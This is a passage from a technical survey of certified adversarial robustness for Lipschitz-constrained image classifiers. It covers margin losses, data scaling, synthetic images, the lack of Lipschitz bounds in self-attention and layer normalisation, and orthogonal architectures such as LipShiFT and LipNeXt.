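In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues used a fixed handicap, adding the full margin required at ε to every rival logit from the start. In the example, this handicap of ε · K raises the rival logits to 1.2 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues found that it constrained the network so strongly that they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting. The gap between clean and certified accuracy then widened, and the overall results were worse than with EMMA.

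They also train at a larger radius than they certify. The training radius starts at a tenth of the test radius, reaches twice the test radius halfway through training and stays there.

The table compares EMMA with the TRADES version of GloRo on a 12-block, 256-channel LiResNet, the architecture with linear residual branches.

| Dataset | Certified at 36/255, TRADES | Certified at 36/255, EMMA | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA |
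|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 66.3% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.3% | 37.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.8% | 30.0% | 45.8% | 43.6% |

EMMA's gain in certified accuracy grows with the number of classes, as expected from the argument about changing rivals. But on the two datasets with more classes, EMMA also reduced clean accuracy by two to four points. Part of its advantage may therefore come from putting more weight on robustness, and a larger λ in the TRADES version might have had the same effect.

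### Logit annealing

EMMA stops widening a margin once it reaches the target, while the logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues gradually reduces the push to widen it. They designed this loss to replace certificate regularization, a term that Singla and colleagues had added to cross-entropy to reward every correct prediction in proportion to its margin. The gradient of that reward jumps when a prediction becomes correct. It also grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches 1, so the easiest images can dominate a training batch.

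Logit annealing subtracts an offset ξ from the true score, divides all the scores by a temperature T and applies the softmax. If p is the resulting probability of the true class, the loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p

The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as the margin grows. Lai and colleagues mostly use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor is then 0.71 at a margin of zero, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2, so an image with a wide margin has little influence on the weights.

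They spare such images because, they argue, a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot give every image a wide margin. They support this with a theorem that sets a lower limit on the average margin loss over the training set. The limit rises as the network family becomes less flexible, and they bound that flexibility by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an input vector, divided by the target margin. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image has a length of about 28, so for a 1-Lipschitz network the bound on flexibility is far above 1 and the lower limit on the loss is negative. This rules nothing out, because a margin loss cannot be negative. Their better evidence is that no training image reached a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for wide margins.

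In a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at radius 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6% and clean accuracy by half a point. In a medium-sized network with BRO layers on CIFAR-10, however, logit annealing raised certified accuracy by 0.8 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.0 points at 108/255.

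### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

The loss settings largely determine how a network trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert built one architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending only on the loss.

For a given set of decision boundaries, a network gives the largest possible certificates when its score is the distance to the nearest boundary. Béthune and colleagues show that a classifier with the best possible accuracy cannot exceed these certificates. Larger average certificates require moving the boundaries, which means misclassifying some inputs.

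Leino (2023) notes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that images of different classes in the benchmark datasets are much further apart than the radii researchers usually try to certify. In principle, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust at those radii. That leaves capacity and data as possible reasons why trained networks are not.

### Why many classes hurt

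Hu and colleagues used ImageNet itself to test the effect of the number of classes. They put the 1,000 classes in random order and built ten subsets from the first 100, the first 200 and so on. On each subset they trained a LiResNet with EMMA at a radius of 1 and an ordinary LiResNet with plain cross-entropy.

Going from 100 to 1,000 classes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, but it reduced both the clean and the certified accuracy of the robust network by about 30 points. The robust network had more training images on the larger subsets, so a shortage of images cannot explain the drop.

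They attribute the drop to the larger number of classes, which creates more borders that each need a gap of 2ε between certified points, but they did not test this separately. The experiment also used a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, and the drop may be smaller at 36/255. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, since many ImageNet photographs show several objects and some have the wrong label. A network that assigns similar scores to two objects in the same photograph cannot have a wide margin there.

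### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Suppose the labels contain some random noise, and a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d numbers, more closely than it could without fitting the noise. Then its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

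√(nd / p)

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, typically within about L/√d of its average. The probability that such a function fits the noise in n labels is only about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family of networks with p parameters contains, in effect, about e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

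Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 would therefore take about nd parameters, whereas about n can be enough for a rough fit. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million, while the original LiResNet for that dataset has 49 million parameters. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images at the usual resolution, nd is over 190 billion, about a hundred times the parameter count of the largest certified networks.

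These numbers indicate how the requirement grows but are not exact thresholds. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with its constants, which include a factor of 1/512. With the other constants set to 1, the theorem proves only that the 49-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.003, which does not rule out a 1-Lipschitz fit. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit label noise. Later work relaxes some other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs without the isoperimetry property, and *Four Extensions* covers functions with several outputs, such as the class scores of an image classifier.

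### Why tight certificates need still more

A network's decision boundaries may be robust even when Lipschitz-based certification cannot prove it. Leino shows that piecewise-linear networks, which include all ReLU and MinMax networks, are limited in how tightly their robustness can be certified.

Suppose one class fills the lower-left quadrant of a plane and the other class fills the rest, so the decision boundary consists of the negative halves of the two axes. The point (3, 4) is at distance 5 from this boundary. The function max(x, y) has the right boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its value at that point is 4, so it certifies a radius of only 4. Points at an equal distance from the corner lie on an arc, while the level sets of a function made of two flat pieces are made of straight lines. Adding a third piece, (x + y)/√2, keeps the boundary and raises the value at (3, 4) to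 4.95. More pieces can bring the certificate closer to 5, but no finite number will make it exact everywhere.

A boundary in thousands of dimensions has many such corners, so certifying it tightly takes more network capacity than representing it. Leino warns that enlarging the network may make it generalise less well and suggests developing smooth activation functions instead.

### Whether certified networks underfit

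Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, concluded that limited capacity was the main obstacle in practice. A LiResNet with about a dozen blocks and 512 channels could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, and enlarging it helped little. Hu and colleagues suspect that the cause is slack accumulated across the layers' bounds.

Prach and Lampert dispute the general claim. They trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network and an eight-layer fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without data augmentation and with a large offset of √2. Both fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected network was certifiably robust on nearly all of them at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images.

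The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet with random crops, flips and other distortions, so the network rarely saw the same image twice and had to fit far more than 50,000 images. Prach and Lampert showed that networks have enough capacity to fit the fixed training set if trained long enough, but they add that this does not mean the same networks could fit a much larger dataset.

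### What the dense layers added

The *Recipe* paper's remedy was to add fully connected (dense) layers near the end of the network. Eight layers with 2,048 units each add about 34 million parameters but little computation.

The Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense (CHORD) layer adds the identity to a square matrix V of free weights and orthogonalises the sum with the Cholesky method. If V is zero, the layer returns its input unchanged, which makes a stack of these layers easier to train. The convolutions keep GloRo's penalty, because orthogonalising them requires Fourier transforms of every feature map.

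The next table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 after each successive change to a baseline LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels. The baseline's training data already included some synthetic images.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Add 8 ordinary dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonalise the two layers after the blocks | 74.5% | 44.9% |
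| Replace the 8 dense layers with CHORD layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Use better synthetic data | 78.1% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adding dense layers gave the largest gain, and the CHORD construction added a further 1.1 points. Using 16 dense layers instead of 8 added only 0.3 points. Blocks that mix information between all positions of the image, a substitute for attention, added at most 0.3 points on either dataset, and Hu and colleagues left them out.

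In a separate comparison with the final training setup, networks with CHORD layers and networks with matrix-exponential layers both certified 78.1% on CIFAR-10. Cayley layers reached 77.2%, ordinary dense layers with GloRo's penalty reached 77.0%, and SLL layers reached 75.6%. Each epoch took 51 seconds with the matrix exponential and 32 seconds with CHORD.

The benefit of the dense layers depends heavily on synthetic images. Trained on real images only, the network with CHORD layers certified 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100. The original LiResNet certified 66.9% and 38.3% without synthetic images, so the changes to the architecture added 2.3 and 0.7 points. When both networks were trained with synthetic images, the changes added 5.6 and 5.0 points.

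The *Recipe* paper's improvement on ImageNet also seems to come almost entirely from synthetic data. The paper raised certified accuracy from 35.0% to 38.3% by adding CHORD layers and two million synthetic images together. When Lai and colleagues trained the new architecture without synthetic images, its certified accuracy was 35.3%, and with two million images from a newer generator it was 38.4%.

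### Synthetic images

The idea of training on generated images came from adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models only on the original training set and added their output to it. This considerably improved accuracy under attack, and even unrealistic images made by sampling random numbers helped.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, applied the method to deterministic certificates. Their diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images, was trained only on the CIFAR training set. They replaced 70% of the images in each epoch with synthetic ones, so the extra data did not lengthen training.

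Adding synthetic images to the training data raised certified accuracy for every type of network tested. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the largest LOT network went from 64.4% to 69.1%, and the largest LiResNet went from 65.2% to 68.1%. Training the LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 added about 1.5 points with synthetic images but did not help without them.

The synthetic images helped most in networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy, and they mostly closed that gap. In the LOT network, the gain came mainly from classifying more test images correctly, and the certified radii hardly changed. Altstidl and colleagues caution that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, which is as large as many published differences between methods.

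The *Recipe* paper varied the share of synthetic images, with these certified accuracies at 36/255:

| Real to synthetic images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

A network trained only on synthetic images certified six percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test set than one trained only on real photographs. Altstidl and colleagues had also found that training on synthetic images alone worked better than training on real images alone.

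The mixtures probably also differed in the amount of training. Lai and colleagues, who followed the same recipe, describe adding the synthetic images to 256 real ones in each batch, so a 1:3 ratio gives a batch of 1,024. Some of the gain from 1:1 to 1:3 may therefore come from processing more images.

Hu and colleagues think synthetic images help because they are easier to classify on average, noting that training accuracy rises faster on them. They argue that a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorise outliers and images close to a boundary, which does not make it more robust. Diluting these images with easy ones would then leave more capacity for a robust boundary. In standard training, by contrast, too many synthetic images can reduce accuracy, and they suggest that ordinary networks can fit hard examples and learn from them. They did not test this explanation, for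 example by removing the hard real images.

Their final figures of 78.1% and 50.1% also depend on data from outside the CIFAR training sets. The diffusion models were trained only on those sets, but a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images then scored every synthetic image, and Hu and colleagues discarded the 20% for which it was least confident of the intended label. At a ratio of 1:1, this filter added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, so it explains only a small part of the gain. Lai and colleagues also trained on filtered synthetic images that earlier papers had released.

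### How much the amount of data matters

Prach and Lampert argue that the main obstacle is the number of training images. They construct a problem in which robust learning takes far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one last coordinate that is tiny. The sign of the last coordinate always gives the correct label, so an ordinary classifier can be perfect using that coordinate alone. A small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn an arbitrary table that assigns a label to every combination of the other coordinates.

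Sixteen such coordinates give 65,536 combinations. A learner with 1,000 training examples has seen at most 1.5% of them and can only guess at the rest, so its robust accuracy is about 50%, even though the full table would be a perfectly robust classifier. The number of examples required doubles with each added coordinate.

To see whether real images are similar, they used principal component analysis, which splits images into directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. In CIFAR-10, the directions after the first 512 together contain only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network given only these faint directions still classified about 85% of test images correctly. When they kept only the faint directions and the 16 strongest, an ordinary network reached 86%, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint features that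 help an ordinary classifier but that a robust one cannot use.

They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, the gains from more data shrank, so the five points per doubling cannot continue indefinitely.

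Altstidl and colleagues found much weaker effects from adding more synthetic images. Their best LOT network certified 68.9% with one million, 69.1% with five million and 69.0% with ten million. One likely reason is that the network trained on only about 21 million synthetic images over its 600 epochs, counting repeats, so with ten million available it used each about twice. The generator was also trained on the same 50,000 photographs, which may limit how much its images can add. Prach and Lampert report that their scaling trend continues when they add synthetic images, so the two groups do not fully agree on when the gains stop.

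## Why attention has no Lipschitz bound, and what has been tried instead

Ordinary image classifiers with more parameters and training data are often transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token) and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Skip connections go around both, and layer normalisation keeps the tokens at a similar scale. The skip connections give the loose bound 1 + K_g, but the more basic problem is that self-attention has no Lipschitz constant, and layer normalisation has either none or a very large one.

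### How self-attention works

Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights that it computes from the tokens themselves. Three trained matrices turn a token x_i into a query Qx_i, a key Kx_i and a value Vx_i. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the query's length d:

s_ij = (Qx_i) · (Kx_j) / √d

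A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights P_ij that add up to 1, and the new token i is

Σⱼ P_ij · Vx_j

Most transformers run several of these "heads" side by side and combine their outputs with another matrix.

A convolution applies the same weights to every image, but the weights in attention depend on the image. A patch that shows a dog's ear can therefore take in information from the patches that show the rest of the head, wherever they are. This dependence on the image is also why attention has no Lipschitz bound.

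### A case with two tokens

Suppose there are two tokens, x and t, each a single number, and that Q, K, V and d all equal 1. The new first token is

(x · e^(x²) + t · e^(xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt))

If x is 0, both scores are 0, both weights are 0.5 and the output is t/2, which is 5 when t = 10. If x rises to 0.1, the scores become 0.01 and 1, the weight on the second token rises to 0.73 and the output rises to 7.3. The output has moved 23 times as far as the input. With t = 100, raising x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 50 to 73, which is 2,300 times as far as the input moved.

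The slope at x = 0 is t²/4 + 1/2. One factor of t in t² comes from the score xt, which changes t times as fast as x. The other comes from the values, which differ by t, so shifting weight from one token to the other changes the output in proportion to t. Since t can be any number, the slope has no upper limit.

Attention has no Lipschitz bound because each score is a product of two inputs, and the resulting weights then multiply the inputs again. The softmax is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output changes by at most half as much as the scores do.

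Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when token norms are unbounded, for any nonzero weight matrices. A token equal to zero gives every token the same weight, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding constant offsets to the queries and keys does not make attention Lipschitz.

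### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and offset. Because of the division, it has no Lipschitz bound. Before the scale and offset, the token (s, −s) becomes (1, −1) for any s > 0, and (−s, s) becomes (−1, 1). With s = 0.001, two tokens that are 0.0028 apart end up 2.8 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. This factor is 1/s, so it grows without limit as s shrinks.

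Implementations of layer normalisation usually add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Kim and colleagues show that the layer then has a Lipschitz bound, but one proportional to 1/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a trained scale of 1, the layer stretches small differences between tokens whose entries are nearly equal by a factor of 1,000. In a transformer with 12 blocks and two of these layers per block, the normalisation alone would contribute a factor of 10⁷² to the product bound.

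Hu and colleagues warn in the LiResNet paper that removing normalisation layers can seriously reduce performance. CenterNorm is a gentler alternative that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so the layer's Lipschitz constant stays close to 1 if the trained scale also stays close to 1. However, CenterNorm does not bring tokens to a common scale, which is much of the reason for normalising them.

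### Why bounded pixel values are not enough

The two-token example needs a large t, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues considered relying on this, but noted that the constant can still be too large to be useful and that the range of inputs to each layer depends on the trained weights of the layers before it. A sigmoid would force every layer's input into a fixed range, but it flattens out at both ends, which could make the gradients vanish.

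A bound by Castin and colleagues, which Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, compare with their own, gives an idea of the numbers. For N tokens of length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4N + 1) + N )

where A is the product of the query and key matrices, divided by √d. A colour patch of 14 × 14 pixels contains 588 numbers between 0 and 1, so its length is at most √588, or about 24. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 256 such patches. With d = 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for a single attention layer is about 4,100. The skip connection can then double the length of the tokens, which roughly quadruples the bound for the next attention layer.

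Layer normalisation would limit the length of a 64-number token to 8, which would reduce the attention bound to about 440. But the normalisation itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the combined bound for the two layers would be about 440,000.

Yudin and colleagues derive a bound that also takes the attention weights into account. The softmax is steepest when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is almost flat when one token has nearly all the weight, or when many tokens have equal weights. On a large vision transformer, their bound is tighter than Castin and colleagues'. But the bound describes the slope at one input, and a certificate would need the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around the image. They used their analysis to design a training penalty, which improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR and Imagenette. They did not certify any predictions with it.

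### Attention by squared distance

Kim and colleagues' own solution was to change the score. Their version uses the same matrix Q for queries and keys and scores two tokens by how close they are:

s_ij = −‖Qx_i − Qx_j‖² / √d

A distant token now gets an exponentially small weight, so it has almost no effect on the output. In the two-token example, the slope of the first output with respect to its own token is at most about 1.3 for all token values.

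The bound holds only if queries and keys share the same matrix. Suppose instead that the query matrix doubles a token and the key matrix leaves it unchanged. For the tokens t and 3t, the first query is 2t, which is equally far from both keys. Both tokens then get a weight of 0.5 even though they are 2t apart, so the slope again grows without limit as t grows.

Squared-distance attention has a Lipschitz bound on the whole input space. As Luo and colleagues point out, the bound does not depend on the size of the inputs, but it does depend on the number of tokens. For one head, and leaving out the norms of the weight matrices, it is

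√(N/d) · (4c + 1)

where c is the solution of c · e^(c+1) = N − 1 and grows roughly like the logarithm of N. With d = 64, the bound is 29 for 256 tokens and 75 for 1,024 tokens, the number in an image twice as wide and twice as high. Twelve layers with a bound of 29 have a product bound of about 3 × 10¹⁷, even without skip connections.

This bound may be loose. When Kim and colleagues searched for the steepest slope, it seemed to grow only like the logarithm of N. Without the factor √N, the bound for 256 tokens would fall from 29 to 1.8. But the search was unreliable, and they left the question open.

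Replacing dot products with squared distances in the attention score does little harm to what the network can learn. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on predicting the next character of a text, the best test loss was 1.017 with ordinary attention and 1.008 with squared distances (lower is better). Also dividing each attention layer by a Lipschitz bound gave a loss of 1.029, although the network then needed 16 layers instead of 8 or 12. That bound was based on the largest change in any one coordinate, and it is smaller than the l2 bound needed for image certificates.

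For images, the l2 bound has severely limited certified accuracy. *CertViT* (2023), by Gupta and Verma, used squared-distance attention in pretrained vision transformers and then reduced their Lipschitz bounds. Gupta and Verma warn that simply forcing the bound down leaves clean and certified accuracy very low. On CIFAR-10, their network had a clean accuracy of 75.1%, close to that of the small convolutional networks, but a certified accuracy of only 33.1% at radius 36/255. Certified accuracy at the same radius was 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

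### Attention with a constant of 1

OLSA, the one-Lipschitz attention layer of Xu and colleagues, relies on orthogonal weight matrices. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it did much better than CertViT, reaching 56.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, treat attention as a gradient step, as the convex potential layer does for a small network. Their layer maps a token x to

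x − η · Σⱼ P_j · Ay_j

where the y_j are the tokens it attends to, A is a trained matrix and the weights P_j come from a softmax over the products x · Ay_j. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if the step size η is small enough. The limit is 2 divided by the largest possible value of ‖Ay‖², so it exists only when the tokens come from a bounded region.

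The size of that region limits η. If A has norm 1 and the tokens can be as long as the patches above, η can be at most 2/588, or about 0.0034. The layer then changes a token by at most 0.08, while the token can have a length of 24.

The constant of 1 also applies only when x changes and the other tokens y_j stay the same. Altering an image can change all of its tokens at once, and Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists for changes in the y_j. Their main result is that these networks can approximate every single-output function with matching Lipschitz limits. This result is theoretical and does not provide certified accuracies.

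### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz limit

LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer by Qi and colleagues, uses CenterNorm, gives the residual branches smaller weights, and scores tokens by cosine similarity, the dot product of a query and a key after dividing each by its length. Dividing by length has the same weakness near zero as layer normalisation. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the official code sets the protective constant ε to zero, which may leave the network without any Lipschitz bound. LipsFormer also does not limit its weight matrices during training. Qi and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy but no certified accuracy.

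Newhouse and colleagues limit the weights after every training step and divide the attention scores by d instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d suits random vectors, whose dot products are typically about √d in size when their entries have variance 1. The dot product of two perfectly aligned vectors is d. With the smaller scores, attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as the root mean square of each token's entries is at most 1. This constant measures change by the token that changes most, rather than by the l2 norm over the whole input. Their skip connections take a weighted average of the input and the branch's output, so a block is 1-Lipschitz if its branch is.

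They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

With a useful bound, the network lost almost half its accuracy, and when it matched the ordinary transformer, the bound was useless for certification. The bound is probably very loose, since the largest activation on a sample of 393,000 tokens was 160 in the network with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the trade-off between accuracy and a small bound is less severe on easier tasks.

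Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radius for any of these networks. Their only robustness test used two small CIFAR-10 networks without attention. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, but the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and considered Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

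### Mixing patches with fixed weights

Another option is to use the same mixing weights for every image. For an image cut into a 16 × 16 grid, a trained 256 × 256 matrix W holds one weight for each pair of positions. The layer computes X + WX, where X has one row per position. This is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the norm of I + W. However, the layer can no longer adapt its weights to each image.

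In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues compared fixed mixing with OLSA in networks with 12 blocks and 256 channels. "Linear" means they also replaced the feed-forward network with a linear residual branch. The accuracies are for radius 36/255.

| How patches exchange information | Feed-forward part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | ordinary | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Fixed mixing matrix | ordinary | 62.6% | 33.7% |
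| Fixed mixing matrix | linear | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet (convolution) | none | 66.9% | 38.3% |

With the same feed-forward part, fixed weights scored six points higher than OLSA on CIFAR-10 and five points higher on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues did not test OLSA with the linear branch, which might have helped OLSA too. They also tried squared-distance attention and found it uncompetitive, but gave no figures.

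The table probably overstates LiResNet's lead because its LiResNet figures match those of the 512-channel network, not the 256-channel one. At equal width, the lead over the best transformer variant would be 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

### Shifting instead of attention

LipShiFT (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) has no mixing weights. It starts from ShiftViT, a vision transformer that replaces attention with a shift, which moves some channels by one position so that each patch receives part of its neighbours' information. A shift only moves numbers around, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. LipShiFT also replaces group normalisation, a relative of layer normalisation, with CenterNorm, and uses MinMax activations, linear residual branches and the EMMA loss. Hu and colleagues later used shifts in LipNeXt.

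The next table compares certified accuracy at radius 36/255. LipShiFT and LiResNet have about 49 million parameters each, and CertViT has between 41 and 91 million.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| LipShiFT with synthetic images | 65.2% | 35.8% | not tested |
| LiResNet with synthetic images | 70.0% | 41.5% | 33.6% |

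LipShiFT's certified accuracy is far above CertViT's but about five points below LiResNet's on both CIFAR datasets, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.5 points lower than LiResNet's (73.6% against 82.1%). Menon and colleagues call it a transformer, but it doesn't use attention, the layer that made transformers hard to certify. Certified accuracy rose as they increased the network's size from 21 million to 195 million parameters, although the two largest networks had not converged after 800 epochs.

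Menon and colleagues may report certified accuracies that are too high because of how they handle dropout, a training technique that sets a random share p of a layer's values to zero. They multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p when they certify images, which is valid only if the trained network also multiplies its signals by 1 − p. The standard dropout layer in PyTorch, the library they used, instead enlarges the remaining values during training and passes all values through unchanged afterwards. Unless their code handles dropout differently, the bound is too small and the certified radii are too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The radii would be 11% too large at the lowest dropout rate they compared, 0.1, and 150% too large at the highest, 0.6. The highest rate gave the best certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling, and the worst clean accuracy.

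LipShiFT's accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 65.0% on CIFAR-10, above its certified accuracy of 63.2%. This is consistent with valid certificates but does not prove them valid, because the attacks could expose an inflated certificate only by changing predictions that it covered.

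## Billion-parameter networks without attention or convolution

LipNeXt (Hu et al., ICLR 2026) replaces attention with shifts, as LipShiFT does, but combines them with exactly orthogonal matrices. Its blocks consist of these shifts, square orthogonal matrices and an activation that takes absolute values. Each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so training does not need to estimate any norms. The largest versions certify more images at 36/255 than any earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparisons.

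### Training an orthogonal matrix directly

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and uses an update rule that keeps it orthogonal, a method called manifold optimisation. Cayley, LOT and BRO layers instead train an unconstrained matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one. Mathematicians have long used manifold optimisation, but Hu and colleagues know of no earlier use of it for certification.

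The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all matrices of that size, much as the points at distance 1 from the origin form a sphere. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line, so it leaves the surface. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* mentions one remedy, which is to take the ordinary step and then project the weights back onto the surface. LipNeXt instead removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface and then moves along the surface.

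Let X be the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The projected gradient is

G − X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX)

Multiplying this by Xᵀ gives A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), which changes sign when transposed. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, as in the SOC layer, so the update

X_new = X · exp(−ηA)

multiplies one orthogonal matrix by another, and the result is orthogonal. Here η is the learning rate, up to a constant factor.

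For example, let X be the 2 × 2 identity, let G have rows (0.3, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.2), and let η be 0.1. The ordinary step gives a matrix with rows (0.97, 0.01) and (−0.05, 0.98), which shrinks every vector, by up to 4.5%. A has rows (0, −0.3) and (0.3, 0), so the exponential step rotates X by 0.03 radians and changes no lengths.

LipNeXt combines this with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each entry's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. Entries of A that mirror each other across the diagonal have equal size and opposite sign, so Adam divides them by the same number and A stays skew-symmetric. The published pseudocode leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ, which is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the steps would not generally preserve orthogonality without it.

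### Making the steps cheap

The exact exponential of a large matrix takes a lot of computation. The other standard ways of staying on the surface use a QR factorisation, an inverse or a matrix square root. They all need operations besides matrix multiplication (*Efficient Optimization with Orthogonality Constraint*, 2025), and these operations are hard to parallelise (*An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold*, 2026). Ablin and Peyré's landing method uses only matrix multiplication (*Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold*, 2025), but it only pulls the weights gradually towards the surface.

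Hu and colleagues keep the exponential but use fewer terms of its series when the step is small. They measure the step by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last column gives the largest change in length that this truncation can cause in one step, a bound derived from the series.

| Frobenius norm of the step | Last term kept | Largest change in length |
|---|---|---|
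| below 0.05 | A²/2 | 0.00002% longer |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | A³/6 | 0.004% shorter |
| 0.25 to 1 | A⁴/24 | 0.08% shorter |
| 1 or more | exact exponential | none |

Each update then adds at most five matrix multiplications. Hu and colleagues expect small steps because large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001. But a step's Frobenius norm also grows with the width of the matrix. If every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 step had size 0.001, the norm would be about 4, and the optimiser would have to compute the exact exponential. The widest networks therefore save computation only if most entries are much smaller than the learning rate.

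The truncation errors also add up. A thousand steps with a norm of 0.25, all rotating the same plane, would shrink vectors in that plane by about 4%. At the end of each epoch, the optimiser therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the closest orthogonal matrix.

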